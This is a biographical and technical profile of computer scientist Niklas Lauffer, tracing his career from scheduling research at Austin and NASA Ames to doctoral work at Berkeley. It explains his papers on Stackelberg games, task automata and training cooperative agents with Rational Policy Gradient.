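# Niklas Lauffer: from formal methods to multi-agent AI safety

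## Education, advisers and posts, 2017 to 2026

Niklas Lauffer is a computer scientist who works on AI safety, mostly on situations where several AI systems, or AI systems and people, have to act together. He studied at the University of Texas at Austin and then at the University of California, Berkeley, where he finished his doctorate in spring 2026. The Berkeley Artificial Intelligence Research lab (BAIR, 2026) listed his next post as research scientist at Google DeepMind. He had not yet started that job on 2 July 2026, the date of his interview in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Fellows' Spotlight*.

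His early papers are about schedules and control systems, while the latest are about agents, which are language models that take actions over many steps, such as sending messages or editing code. The same few terms appear in all of them.

### The basic terms

A *policy* is a rule that sets what an agent does in each situation, or the probability of each action it could take. For two cyclists meeting head-on on a narrow path, "keep right" and "toss a coin to choose a side" are both policies. A cyclist without a policy could find one by trying left and right over many encounters and repeating whatever worked. This is an example of *reinforcement learning*, which means training an agent by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible.

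A *best response* is a policy that gets the highest possible reward given the other agents' policies. On a road, for example, the best response is to keep to the same side as everyone else, though neither side is better in itself.

Game theorists classify such encounters by how far the players' interests agree. The game is *common-payoff* if the riders share one reward, as when they care only that nobody falls. It is *zero-sum* if one rider's gain is the other's loss, as when they race for the last space in a bicycle rack. *General-sum* games include both of these, as well as games in which interests partly agree and partly conflict. For example, both riders may want to avoid a crash, but each would rather the other braked.

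In *self-play* an agent plays with copies of itself. The copies may all learn to keep left or all learn to keep right, and either way they can pass each other without colliding. *Cross-play* pairs an agent with partners that trained separately, so an agent that keeps left can collide with one that keeps right. Lauffer's papers on coordination deal with failures of this sort.

*Formal methods* are mathematical techniques for stating exactly what a system must do, and for checking that a system does it or building one that does. For the cyclists, one would state the requirement that the two never occupy the same metre of path at the same moment, then prove that a given pair of policies meets it in every case, including untested ones.

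### Austin and NASA Ames, 2017 to 2021

Lauffer took a bachelor's degree in computer science and mathematics at Austin. The fullest record of these years is his CV, written before he completed his doctorate. It is his own account, which matters most for work he shared with others.

From 2017 he was a student researcher in the Autonomous Systems Group under Ufuk Topcu. He says his work there ranged from planning theory to hardware, and that he wrote flight software for a quadcopter and built a drone controlled by a neural network. He counts more than five papers from the group, including one on learning an opponent's preferences that wasn't published until 2023. In the interview, he said the group introduced him to multi-agent systems and to the difficulty of making AI systems act reliably under uncertainty. He also lists a 2020 course on homotopy type theory, a branch of mathematical logic,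 under his teaching.

In 2019 Lauffer and Topcu published a workshop paper on how to explain to people why a scheduling problem has no solution. Lauffer spent the summers of 2019 and 2020 as an intern at NASA's Ames Research Center, in the planning and scheduling group under Jeremy Frank. There he worked on the related question of what a planner should do when no schedule can meet every requirement.

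The journal paper, *On Expected Value Strong Controllability* (Lauffer, Lassiter and Frank, 2023), did not appear until November 2023. It concerns plans in which the planner controls the timing of some events but not others. A rover's operators, for example, can decide when it sets off but not exactly how long the drive will take. Earlier methods looked for a schedule that would satisfy every requirement, or would do so with an acceptably small risk of failure. When no such schedule existed, which is common, many of them returned nothing. Lauffer and colleagues report that a fixed schedule can solve only 184 of the 1,800 problems in a car-sharing benchmark and 1,929 of the 4,380 in a rover benchmark.

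Their remedy is to give each requirement a value and to look for the schedule with the highest expected total. If q(c) is the value of requirement c, the expected value of a schedule s is

g(s) = Σ q(c) × P(c holds under s),

where the sum runs over all the requirements. If a requirement depends only on the planner's own choices, its probability is one or zero. If it depends on outside events, the probability lies somewhere in between and shifts with the schedule. Requirements that the mission cannot do without, such as the drive itself, stay compulsory.

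Their running example is a rover with two pictures to take. It drives for 45 minutes, then spends 15 minutes photographing a dust devil. The rover should be watching when the dust devil dies out, which will happen at an unknown time between minutes 40 and 70. The second picture, of a fixed target, takes 10 minutes and should be finished in the best light, between minutes 60 and 70. If the rover starts on the dust devil at minute 45, it finishes the second picture at minute 70, just in time. If it waits until minute 50, it misses the light but has a better chance of catching the end of the dust devil. Waiting is better if the value of the dust devil multiplied by the gain in probability is greater than the value of good light. If waiting adds ten percentage points, the dust devil has to be worth more than ten times as much as the light.

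Minimising risk can also lead to a schedule with a lower expected value, even when every requirement could in principle be met. Lauffer and colleagues give the example of two activities that start together and last 2 and 3 time units on average, each with a standard deviation of 1. A later event must come between 1 and 3 units after the end of each activity. Scheduling that event at 4.5 gives a 61% risk of breaking at least one requirement, compared with 67% at 4. But if the requirement on the longer activity is worth 3 and the other is worth 1, scheduling the event at 4 has the higher expected value, 2.53 compared with 2.50.

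To compute good schedules, they replace each probability curve with straight segments below it. This turns the task into a standard type of optimisation problem and makes the estimate cautious. Solving time can grow exponentially with the size of the problem, but in their tests most cases took under half a second and the hardest took under two minutes.

The schedules described so far are fixed in advance. According to his CV, Lauffer's own contribution was to the next step, rescheduling while the plan is under way, for which he formulated the theory and programmed the simulations. By then the planner may have learned, for example, that the drive is over and the dust devil is still going. The method holds past events fixed, drops the outcomes that time has ruled out, rescales the remaining probabilities and solves the problem again. It then compares the expected values of the old and new plans,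 given what is now known, and switches only if the new plan's is higher, so no switch or series of switches can lower the expected value. The proof holds whatever rule decides when to reschedule.

This guarantee is about averages, so on a particular day the old plan might have turned out better. It also rules out a loss without promising a gain of any particular size, so Lauffer and colleagues measured the gain in simulation. They compared the fixed schedule's expected value with the total value achievable. Rescheduling recovered as much as a third of the shortfall on problems from a robotics benchmark called HEATlab, and 10% on the rover problems. Skewed probabilities reduced the benefit. Because the original problems left little to improve, the team had made them harder by halving the time available in both sets and adding requirements to the rover problems.

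The papers are consistent with Lauffer's account of the division of labour, but they provide limited evidence for it. NASA's repository holds an earlier version of *On Expected Value Strong Controllability* whose abstract covers fixed schedules and does not mention rescheduling. Lauffer calls the journal article a first-author paper, and his name comes first on its title page, although William Lassiter's comes first in the running heads.

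### Berkeley, 2021 to 2026

Lauffer began the doctorate in 2021 with two advisers from rather different traditions, Stuart Russell and Sanjit Seshia. Russell co-wrote *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the standard AI textbook. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Our People* page lists autonomous weapons and the long-term relation of AI to humanity among Russell's current concerns. Lauffer worked at that centre, a Berkeley group for AI safety research, throughout the doctorate. Seshia works in formal methods. *Ph.D. Dissertations* (2026), a list of that year's Berkeley theses on ODBMS.org, includes several that Seshia supervised, one of them on the automated verification of hardware and software security.

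The publications on Lauffer's CV divide in much the same way. Lauffer wrote three papers with Seshia, Beyazit Yalcinkaya and Marcell Vazquez-Chanlatte between 2022 and 2024 that describe tasks as automata, simple machines that track progress through a task step by step. Lauffer wrote the two main coordination papers, of 2023 and 2025, with Russell, Micah Carroll and Michael Dennis. Ameesh Shah, another of Seshia's doctoral students, belongs to both groups of collaborators and co-wrote four of the listed papers with Lauffer. The 2025 paper on Rational Policy Gradient, a method for training agents to cope with unfamiliar partners, is the only one listed that has both advisers as co-authors. Lauffer also joined larger teams for Welfare Diplomacy, a game for testing cooperation between language models, and for a 2025 report on multi-agent risk, the harm that can arise from how AI systems interact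 even if each is safe alone.

Two fellowships supported Lauffer's doctorate. He dates the first, a Graduate Research Fellowship from the US National Science Foundation, to 2023. In 2022 he had been one of 42 finalists for a Hertz Fellowship, from more than 750 applicants. In 2024 he became a fellow of the Cooperative AI Foundation, which supports research on cooperation in systems that involve AI. He told the Foundation that the best part of the fellowship had been the company of the other fellows, because it is hard to find people with similar problems and methods in such a small subfield. He also reviewed grant applications for the Foundation in 2024 and 2025.

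He spent a good deal of his time helping to run the Center for Human-Compatible AI. He helped to organise its internship programme from 2023 to 2025 and its workshops in 2024 and 2025, which he says over 300 researchers attended. He also ran its all-hands meetings, which he says included more than 150 talks by inside and outside speakers. He taught on Berkeley's introductory AI course in 2022 and again in 2026. His CV names seven people he mentored. Two of them, Thomas Chen and Nikhil Pitta, wrote a 2025 paper with Lauffer and Shah about dividing a task among a team of agents. All four names have the asterisk that usually marks equal contribution.

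In the summer of 2025 Lauffer was a research intern at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and evaluations to AI developers. He worked in its Reasoning and Agents team on training language-model agents for long tasks, mainly in software. He then wrote two papers with colleagues there, one on a training method and one on a benchmark.

### The dissertation and the move to Google DeepMind

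Lauffer's CV lists May 2026 as the end of his doctorate, and later notices are consistent with that. NataliaFA, who posts for the Cooperative AI Foundation, announced his 25 June talk on Rational Policy Gradient and described his doctorate as recently completed. His homepage is out of date. It still lists him as a fourth-year student, which he would have been in 2024–25, having started in 2021.

Lauffer's thesis is harder to trace. *Ph.D. Dissertations* lists Shah's, *Learning to Solve Long-Horizon Tasks with Formal Logic and Structured Feedback*, but none by Lauffer. Several other graduates in BAIR's showcase are also missing from the list, so little can be inferred from the omission. The closest public substitute for an abstract is the short research summary in the showcase, dated 4 June 2026. It covers adversarial learning (training against opponents that look for an agent's weaknesses)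 in settings where agents cooperate or have mixed motives, the evaluation of safety risks from language-model agents in multi-agent settings, and *covariate shift* in training such agents for long tasks. Covariate shift occurs here when an agent's actions lead it into situations unlike those in its training data.

Lauffer expected to work on agentic safety at Google DeepMind. In the interview he described this as enforcing safety guarantees on language-model agents that act in the real world, and he considers their interaction with people and other agents a critical part of the problem. "Guarantees" is a term from formal methods, in which he trained, but he did not say which techniques he planned to use. Neither BAIR nor the Foundation gave a starting date.

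## Early methods: learning an opponent's preferences and describing tasks as automata

Lauffer's first papers on learning agents consider cases where an agent doesn't know what its opponent wants or lacks a precise statement of its own task. A game-theory paper begun in Topcu's group at Austin addresses the first problem. For the second, Lauffer worked with Seshia at Berkeley on describing tasks as automata.

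In *Human-Understandable Explanations of Infeasibility for Resource-Constrained Scheduling Problems* (2019), Lauffer and Topcu took a space-station timetable in which six two-hour laboratory tasks exactly fill a twelve-hour day and lengthened each task by a minute. They then used a solver to find the smallest sets of requirements that now conflicted, such as the fixed order of the tasks and the length of the day. In *Training Classifiers For Feedback Control With Safety In Mind* (2021), Poonawala, Lauffer and Topcu trained classifiers that choose a mobile robot's next control action directly from its sensor readings. They analysed the classifiers with Lyapunov methods, which find a quantity that keeps falling as a system moves and so show that the system settles down.

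### Rangers and poachers

In a Stackelberg game, a leader commits to a strategy and a follower sees it before choosing a best response. The leader's strategy can be *mixed*, meaning it sets the probability of each action and leaves the choice to chance. Los Angeles airport has used such models to randomise its patrol routes, and researchers have used them to plan patrols against poachers. But to compute the best strategy, the leader has to know exactly what the follower wants. Lauffer, Ghasemi and colleagues dropped that requirement in *No-Regret Learning in Dynamic Stackelberg Games* (2022), and also let the leader's circumstances change during the game.

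The example is a park divided into regions, each with its own mix of animals. Every month the rangers, who lead, choose the probability that they will patrol each region. The poachers, who follow, observe these probabilities and lay snares in one region. If the rangers patrol that region, they catch the poachers.

The *state* of the game is the month and what remains of the rangers' annual budget. Distant regions cost more to patrol, and once the money runs out, patrols stop until the next year. The month matters because poaching does more harm at some times, such as the rhinos' mating season. The state affects only the rangers, and the method depends on the poachers' preferences being the same in every state.

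The vector θ* describes those preferences with p weights, one for each type of animal and one for how much the poachers mind being caught, so with three types of animal p is 4. The value of a region to the poachers is the weighted sum of its animal densities if they get away, and minus the capture weight if they don't. The rangers know the densities but not the weights.

*Regret* is the total reward the leader could have expected if it had known the follower's preferences from the start, minus the total it can expect while learning them. A no-regret algorithm is one whose average regret per episode shrinks towards zero as play goes on. In the park example, an episode is one budget year.

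### Learning from each response

If the rangers could only pick a single region, they could learn by trying each one once and recording what the poachers did. Mixed strategies form a continuous range, so the rangers can't try them all, but each response also carries information about strategies they haven't tried.

Suppose there are two regions, one with rhinos and the other with antelope at the same density, and the rangers patrol each half the time. If the poachers go after the rhinos, they must value rhinos at least as much as antelope, because the risk was equal. The rangers then patrol the rhinos 70% of the time and the antelope 30%. If the poachers still choose the rhinos, a rhino must be worth at least 7/3 as much to them as an antelope, because they succeed only 30% of the time with rhinos but would succeed 70% of the time with antelope, and they also run a higher risk of capture.

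In general, if the follower answers strategy x with action b, then the true preferences satisfy

U(x, b; θ*) ≥ U(x, b′; θ*) for every other action b′,

where U is the follower's expected payoff. The algorithm keeps the set of all vectors θ that satisfy every inequality collected so far. It considers only vectors of length one, because doubling all the weights would not change any of the follower's choices.

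Before each episode, the leader makes a plan, working backwards from the last step. For each state, it chooses the combination of strategy, surviving preference vector and predicted response that would give it the highest reward. This is optimistic because the leader assumes whichever surviving vector suits it best. The plan must also leave a safety margin, so that under the assumed vector the predicted response beats every alternative by at least ε. The leader then plays the episode, observes the responses and discards the vectors that would have led to different responses.

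Optimism works here because the leader benefits whether or not its predictions are right. If they are all right, it earns at least as much as it would from the best plan that keeps the margin under the true preferences. If one is wrong, the leader can rule out the assumed preference vector and every vector less than ε away from it. Because of the margin, the predicted response was better than the actual one by at least ε under the assumed vector, but it is no better under any vector that fits the actual response. With the features suitably scaled, changing the vector by less than ε cannot close that gap.

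It follows that any two vectors that led to mistakes lie at least ε apart, so balls of radius ε/2 around them do not overlap. Unit-length vectors with p entries form a surface of p − 1 dimensions, and only a limited number of such balls fit. Lauffer and colleagues put the limit at

(2/ε)^(p−1) mistakes.

Their count treats the surface of a sphere as a solid ball of one lower dimension, which can change the constant but not the exponent.

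The margin has a price, however. By insisting on a clear preference, the leader gives up some reward in every episode, in proportion to ε. Over T episodes of H steps each, the regret is then at most about

C·T·ε + H·(2/ε)^(p−1),

plus a term for bad luck that grows as the square root of T. The constant C depends on the numbers of actions and steps and on the geometry of the game. A wide margin makes the first term large and a narrow one makes the second large. Setting ε = 2T^(−1/p) balances them, and both then grow as T^(1−1/p). The result holds with any probability short of certainty that the user chooses, though a higher probability makes the bound looser.

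With p = 4 and T = 10,000, ε is 0.2 and the bound is 1,000 mistakes, or one for every ten episodes. With 160,000 episodes, the bound is 8,000 mistakes, or one for every twenty. Halving the rate takes 16 times as many episodes when there are four weights, and 1,024 times as many when there are ten. The bound doesn't depend on the number of states, because the leader uses the same vector in every state and a response observed in any of them narrows it down.

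The margin depends on T, so the leader has to know in advance how long the game will last. Lauffer and colleagues also give a version without this requirement. It restarts with a new margin each period, each period is twice as long as the one before, and regret grows at essentially the same rate.

### Tests and limits of the method

For the park, Lauffer and colleagues simulated four regions and three types of animal over 30 episodes of four steps. The rangers had a budget of six units. Patrolling took one unit in two of the regions and two units in the other two, so the rangers could not patrol the two-unit regions every time. The densities, the harm done by poaching and the poachers' preferences were all random.

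They also generated random games with four actions per player. Over 20 episodes, average regret fell more slowly when the follower's preferences had more dimensions, but it was about the same whether the game had 9 states or 31. Both results agree with the theory.

No algorithm existed for this exact problem, so they used Q-learning for comparison, a standard form of reinforcement learning that estimates the value of each action in each state from experience. It did much worse on random games with nine states, but the comparison was rather uneven. To make Q-learning applicable, they had it choose among mixed strategies with probabilities in steps of one tenth, which gives 286 strategies where all four actions are available. The new algorithm already knew the leader's rewards, the rules by which the state changes and the features that matter to the follower. The experiment shows that this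 knowledge helps a lot, but it is weaker evidence of how the algorithm would compare with another method that had the same knowledge.

The guarantee depends on the follower choosing the best response every time and breaking ties in the leader's favour. One careless choice by the poachers could make the rangers permanently discard the true preferences. The follower must also be short-sighted. The model's poachers care only about the current month, so they would not leave the rhinos alone for a year to get the rangers to stop guarding them.

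The follower's payoff must also be a weighted sum of features the leader already knows. Lauffer and colleagues say learning would be hard without this assumption. They consider the dependence on p the most limiting part of the result, and point to a related problem where much faster learning is possible.

The number of states does affect computing time, because before every episode the leader has to solve one optimisation problem for each combination of state and follower action. These problems are nonconvex, so a solution can be better than all nearby ones without being the best overall, and they are NP-hard in general.

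### Tasks as automata

The work with Seshia instead describes a task as a *deterministic finite automaton*. The automaton has a finite set of states, a list of symbols that stand for events, a rule that gives the next state for each state and symbol, a starting state, and one or more accepting states. If a sequence of events ends in an accepting state, the automaton accepts it, which here means the agent has done the task.

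Take a robot that has to carry a parcel to a door without ever stepping in a puddle. Four states are enough:

| Current state | Next state after "parcel" | After "door" | After "puddle" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Carrying | Start | Failed |
| Carrying | Carrying | Delivered | Failed |
| Delivered (accepting) | Delivered | Delivered | Failed |
| Failed | Failed | Failed | Failed |

The sequence "door, parcel, door" ends in Delivered, while "parcel, puddle, door" ends in Failed. An ordinary goal such as "be at the door" doesn't distinguish a robot that has brought the parcel from one that hasn't, because it ignores what happened earlier. The automaton's state records only as much of the past as the task requires.

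One automaton for a complicated task can be very large. If a robot has five separate errands with three states each, a single automaton needs 3⁵ = 243 states to track every combination. Five small automata that must all accept can describe the same task with only 15 states in total, and a person can read each one separately.

*Learning Deterministic Finite Automata Decompositions from Examples and Demonstrations* (Lauffer, Yalcinkaya and colleagues, 2022) showed how to infer such a set from sequences labelled as successes or failures. Every automaton must accept every success, and each failure must be rejected by at least one automaton. The program arranges the examples in a tree, where sequences with the same beginning share a branch. It then uses a SAT solver, which determines whether a set of yes-or-no constraints can all hold at once, to decide which points on the tree count as the same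 state in each automaton.

The right sizes for the automata aren't known in advance, so the program starts with the smallest and adds one state at a time. There may be no single smallest answer. A pair with three states each and a pair with two and four states may both fit the examples, and neither is smaller in every respect. Lauffer and colleagues proved that the search finds every combination of sizes that no other solution beats. In a small test with two ordering rules, it returned one automaton for each rule, whereas a single automaton for both needs nine states.

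Inferring several automata is harder than inferring one, and the program was slower than a standard single-automaton method. With ten examples and ten minutes, the program could infer up to 11 automata when the tasks used two symbols and up to 8 when they used four.

They then used the program to learn from demonstrations, which show an expert at work without labelling anything as a success or failure. An earlier method, Demonstration Informed Specification Search, guesses labelled examples that would explain the expert's behaviour and looks for the task that gives the shortest overall description. Lauffer and colleagues replaced the part that learned a single automaton with their own program. In their test, the expert moved around a grid while wind sometimes blew it south. It had to reach a goal and avoid a hazard, and if it touched a certain kind of square it had to visit another kind before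 finishing. The new version recovered this task exactly, as three automata, from fewer than 60 guessed examples. The single automaton learned earlier had permitted a sequence that the task forbids. The test covered only one task, which suits the method because it divides naturally into separate rules.

A later paper by other researchers, *Efficient Decomposition Identification of Deterministic Finite Automata from Examples* (2025), adopts the 2022 definition and proposes a variant that prioritizes decompositions with fewer states.

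### From automata to actions

Even after a task has been described as an automaton, an agent has to learn to carry it out. In *Compositional Automata Embeddings for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, Yalcinkaya, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues (2024) trained a single policy that receives the task as an input, so a user can give it a new task without retraining. They chose automata because natural-language instructions can be ambiguous.

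A neural network first turns the automata into an *embedding*, a list of 32 numbers. It treats them as a graph whose nodes are the states and transitions, with an extra "AND" node that joins the automata. Information passes along the graph from later states back to the starting states and then to the AND node, whose final numbers are the embedding. The policy uses the embedding and what the agent can currently see to pick an action. After each action, the automata move to their new states and the network computes a new embedding, so the embedding always represents what remains to be done.

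Learning to read automata and to move around at the same time proved too hard, because the agent gets a reward only when it finishes a task. Yalcinkaya and colleagues therefore first trained the network in an artificial setting with no physical world, where the agent just picks the next symbol. Any path through an automaton is a series of small "reach this, avoid that" problems, so they generated random chains of these problems as practice tasks, then randomly changed some transitions to make the tasks more varied.

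They tested the policy in Letterworld, a seven-by-seven grid with letters on some squares. When the embedding network was pretrained and then frozen, the policy completed over 95% of random tasks of the type used in training. Without pretraining, it barely learned. It also completed more than 90% of some tasks with chains of ten symbols, longer than any it had trained on. In a second world with continuous movement, it did less well on tasks of five or more steps, possibly because it ran out of time.

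Another test compared the policy with methods that plan one sub-goal at a time. The agent had to visit an orange square and then a green one. A step-by-step planner goes to the nearest orange square even if that takes it away from the green one. The policy received the whole task as input and learned the shorter route.

The automaton defines success exactly, but it does not prove that the policy will succeed, and the 95% is a measurement. The method also assumes reliable detection of which events have occurred. If a sensor mistakes a puddle for dry floor, the automaton will wrongly record a success. *Provably Correct Automata Embeddings for Optimal Automata-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2025) strengthens the theory with provably correct embeddings, so that a policy using them can still be optimal across many tasks.

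Lauffer says on his CV that he built the pre-training method, and he lists himself as the first author. The published paper lists Beyazit Yalcinkaya first and marks Yalcinkaya, Marcell Vazquez-Chanlatte and Lauffer as equal contributors.

### Dividing a task among a team

Automata can also help when several agents share a task. If all the agents get the same reward, one that did nothing gets as much credit as the others and may learn to keep doing nothing. Giving each agent its own sub-task avoids this, but someone has to decide how to divide the task. In *Learning Symbolic Task Decompositions for Multi-Agent Teams*, Shah, Lauffer and colleagues (2025) had the agents learn how to divide the task while they learned to do it.

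In the main example, two of three robots must meet at headquarters, and then the team must visit a red station and a yellow one. Part of the map is hazardous and only one robot can be there at a time, but the robots don't know this at the start. Many ways of dividing the task are logically valid, and which is fastest depends on the map.

The method, called LOTaD, generates ten candidate divisions of the task, preferring those with small and evenly sized shares. In each training episode it picks one, favouring divisions that have worked well but also trying those it has rarely used. All the robots use copies of one policy, which receives the chosen division and the robot's progress on its own share. A robot can therefore use what it learns about reaching headquarters under one division when it works under another.

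The policy also receives the team's progress on the whole task, and each robot gets a small extra reward when the team finishes. Otherwise a robot that had reached the yellow station might stay in the hazardous area and block a teammate on the way to the red one. When Shah and colleagues removed the information about the whole task, the robots largely failed.

Averaged over five training runs, LOTaD did better in all five test environments than either fixing a division before training or giving every agent the whole task. The published curves show the best of LOTaD's ten candidate divisions at each point, which may slightly overstate its performance. Its final division can be no better than the best of those ten. In one environment, Shah and colleagues found that too few candidates risked leaving out the good divisions, while too many made the search harder.

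All the agents must also receive the same reports of events, which may be impractical outside a simulation. They train together and share one policy, so these results do not show how well any of them would work with a partner trained separately.

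## Training agents to work with unfamiliar partners

Lauffer has two main papers on coordination. The 2023 paper shows what an agent must know about its partner before they start, and the 2025 paper is about training agents to work with unfamiliar partners. In his interview with the Cooperative AI Foundation, Lauffer said he thinks a lot about how agents fail when others behave in ways that training did not cover, and how to detect such failures before they happen.

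### What an agent needs to know about its partner

A driver has to know which side of the road other people drive on, but not where they are going. *Who Needs to Know?* (Lauffer, Shah and colleagues, 2023) formalizes this distinction by defining two partner policies as *strategically equivalent* if they have exactly the same best responses. Equivalent policies form a class, and an agent that knows its partner's class can choose a best response without knowing anything more about the partner.

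Their example is a small common-payoff game. Player X chooses a row, player Y chooses a column, and both receive the number shown.

| | Y plays C | Y plays D | Y plays E |
|---|---|---|---|
| X plays A | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| X plays B | 0 | 1 | 0 |

If Y plays D with probability d, X can expect 1 − d from A and d from B. So A is better if d is below one half, B is better if d is above it, and they are equally good if d is one half. Y's infinitely many mixed strategies therefore fall into three classes. X doesn't need to know how Y divides the remaining probability between C and E.

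Equivalent partners can still lead to different rewards. A is X's best response whether Y never plays D or plays it 40% of the time, but X gets a reward of 1 in the first case and 0.6 in the second. For their computations, Lauffer and colleagues used a finer version of the equivalence relation that also separates policies by the reward a partner can get with them.

The number of classes is always finite, but it can grow exponentially with the number of actions. Suppose two players score only if they pick the same one of ten actions. If one player chooses evenly at random from a subset of the ten, the other's best responses are the actions in that subset. Each non-empty subset therefore gives a different class, for a total of 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023. Partly for this reason, the computations cover only policies that do not randomise.

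In a game with many steps, a policy has to specify an action for every situation that could arise, so there are too many policies to compare one by one. The algorithm therefore works backwards from the last step, where it groups the partner's possible actions by the agent's best reply and the reward that reply earns. One step earlier, it combines each action the partner could take with one group for each situation that could follow, and groups these combinations in the same way. It needs only one member of each later group, because all the members lead to the same replies and rewards. In one test, an earlier method for finding every best-response policy hit a 30-minute limit on any game longer than two steps, while the new algorithm could handle longer games.

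### Classes in the kitchen

Lauffer and colleagues applied the algorithm to Overcooked, a cooperative cooking video game that AI researchers have simplified into a standard test of coordination. In "Locked-in", two cooks share one pot and have seven steps to make a soup. The onion must go in exactly one step after the tomato. If the cooks can see each other, there are two classes, one for each way of dividing the vegetables. Each cook can wait at first to see which vegetable the other goes for.

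If the pot blocks their view, there are six classes. The cooks then have to know in advance both who fetches what and whether the tomato goes in at step 4, 5 or 6.

"Coordination Ring" has a central island that the cooks must walk around without occupying the same spot. They have eleven steps to get an onion and a tomato into the same pot. There is only one class, rather than separate ones for who takes which vegetable, which pot they use and which way they walk. A cook doesn't have to know anything about its partner beforehand, because it can watch what its partner does and respond.

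For this kitchen, Lauffer and colleagues considered only partners who would play optimally from any situation the game could reach, so the result does not cover a partner who stops halfway round for no reason.

They concluded that prior knowledge matters in Overcooked only when both cooks must choose between incompatible plans at the same moment. Such moments are rare, which they believed explained why agents that other researchers had trained without human data cooperated fairly well with people.

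### Why adversaries sabotage cooperative games

In a zero-sum game, self-play tends to make agents robust, because each copy gains by finding the other's weaknesses. In a common-payoff game, exposing a weakness lowers the reward for both copies, so they learn to avoid exposing it and the weakness remains. An obvious remedy is to train the agent, or "victim", with an adversary that earns more the worse the victim does.

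The easiest way for an adversary to lower a shared reward is to stop the task from getting done, which Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025) call *self-sabotage* in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*. In Overcooked, for example, the adversary can stand in front of the plates so that no meals are served. The victim learns nothing from this, because no policy would have worked.

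Their answer is *rationality-preserving policy optimization*. An agent may pursue any objective O, including an adversarial one, as long as its policy πᵢ is a best response to at least one possible partner:

maximise O(π₁, …, πₘ) subject to πᵢ ∈ BR(π′) for some partner policy π′.

BR(π′) is the set of best responses to π′, and π′ can differ from the policy of the agent's actual partner. A cook who always walks anticlockwise can satisfy the constraint, because that may be ideal with a partner who does the same. A cook who blocks the plates violates it, because whatever its partner did, it would earn more with another policy. In a zero-sum game, the constraint does not change adversarial training, because lowering the victim's reward is already the adversary's best response to the victim.

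The constraint rules out pointless harm, but it still allows exploitation. Lauffer and colleagues also tried the game of chicken, where a player gains by pressing on if the other gives way and both lose heavily if neither does. With or without the constraint, the adversary always pressed on and forced the victim to give way.

### A worked example

The same problem affects *adversarial diversity*, a method for finding strategies that are really different from one another. It trains several policies to score well in self-play and badly in cross-play. Lauffer and colleagues show how this goes wrong in another common-payoff game:

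| | Y plays C | Y plays D | Y plays E |
|---|---|---|---|
| X plays A | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| X plays B | 0 | −1 | 1 |

The natural answer is to have one policy that plays A as X and C as Y, and another that plays B and E. Each earns 1 with itself, and they earn 0 with each other. For two policies, the diversity objective is the sum of the two self-play scores minus λ times the sum of the two cross-play scores. With λ = 0.25, the weight in their experiments, this comes to

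(1 + 1) − 0.25 × (0 + 0) = 2.

Now let the first policy play D instead of C. Its self-play score drops to 0.9, but the pairing of B with D earns −1, and the objective rises to

(0.9 + 1) − 0.25 × (0 − 1) = 2.15.

The swap raises the objective whenever λ is above 0.1. But D earns less than C no matter which row X chooses, so D is never a best response, and the constraint rules it out.

Earlier attempts to prevent sabotage, including a method called CoMeDi, made it hard for agents to tell whether they were in self-play or cross-play. That doesn't help here, because D raises the objective even though the players choose without observing anything.

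### How manipulators steer learning

Checking a neural network's policy against every possible partner would be impractical, so *Rational Policy Gradient* (RPG) builds the constraint into training. It gives each agent with an adversarial objective a practice partner, called its *manipulator*, and trains the agent only to maximize its own reward with that partner. The agent's learning therefore always moves towards a best response to some policy. The manipulator takes over the adversarial objective, but can influence that objective only through what the agent learns from their practice together.

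The manipulator's training has to take account of how its behaviour changes the agent's learning. If θ stands for the agent's parameters and φ for the manipulator's, one learning step for the agent is

θ′ = θ + α ∇U(θ, φ),

where U is the agent's expected reward with its manipulator, the gradient is with respect to θ, and α sets the size of the step. The algorithm simulates this step, measures the adversarial objective O with the updated agents, and then changes φ in the direction that would improve O(θ′). It can calculate that direction because θ′ depends on φ. In other words, it differentiates through the agent's update, a technique known as *opponent shaping*. Simulating several steps made learning more stable in small games. The manipulators are no longer needed once training ends.

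Suppose the victim is a cook who always walks clockwise. The manipulator can learn to walk anticlockwise, and the agent that practises with it will learn to do the same so that they can deliver meals together. When the agent meets the victim, they block each other's way without trying to.

Agents also spend a small part of their training with the partners they will meet in tests. Otherwise, a manipulator could lower the scores by keeping its agent in situations so unusual that the agent would perform poorly anywhere else. Too much training with the test partners, however, removes the manipulator's influence.

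### Results in Overcooked, STORM and Hanabi

Lauffer and colleagues made RPG versions of several adversarial methods. The main one for training robust agents is AD-RPG, adversarial diversity with manipulators. In "Cramped Room", a small kitchen, ordinary adversarial diversity scored 240 in self-play and 1.25 in cross-play, and CoMeDi scored 220 and 2. The cross-play scores were low because the agents were blocking the plates, not because they had found incompatible strategies. AD-RPG scored 240 in both self-play and cross-play. The researchers took this to mean that the kitchen offers very little real diversity, so low cross-play scores there are a sign of sabotage.

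STORM is a grid game in which two agents collect red and green coins and earn a reward if they meet and produce the same colour. AD-RPG found two strategies, one for each colour. When agents with different strategies played each other (cross-play), they started with different colours but then picked up a matching coin and earned part of the reward, whereas CoMeDi's cross-play reward fell to zero. In a version where both agents lost 0.1 reward for each step either spent on a particular square, CoMeDi's agents learned to use that square in cross-play, while AD-RPG's avoided it.

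To test robustness, the researchers trained agents five times with each method and paired them across runs and methods. In the simpler kitchens, self-play agents often scored well with others of their own kind and close to zero with the rest. In "Forced Coordination", where one cook has to pass onions to the other, two groups of self-play agents could not work together at all, although they differed only in how strongly training encouraged randomness. An AD-RPG agent receiving the onions did almost perfectly with every partner. In Coordination Ring and the larger "Counter Circuit", AD-RPG agents from different runs scored much higher together than self-play agents did, and rarely scored close to zero.

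The advantage was less clear in Hanabi, a card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other a limited number of hints. The tests used three or four colours instead of the usual five. Self-play with more randomness also did well, and on their project page Lauffer and colleagues describe AD-RPG's results as comparable or stronger.

RPG can also search for weaknesses in a trained agent. In Cramped Room, it found a partner that cut a self-play agent's reward from 240 to 4.6 (the project page gives zero). The agent had learned to move clockwise around its partner and could not coordinate with one that moved anticlockwise.

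The researchers compared two such attacks in a version of STORM where agents cannot see their partners. The first searches for a rational partner that lowers the victim's reward, and the second for a rational partner with whom the victim does badly but another agent does well.

| How the victim trained | Reward in training | Against the lowest-reward attack | Against the comparison attack |
|---|---|---|---|
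| Self-play | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.16 |
| AD-RPG | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.25 |
| Adversarial training with RPG | 0.65 | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| Comparison-based training with RPG | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.84 |

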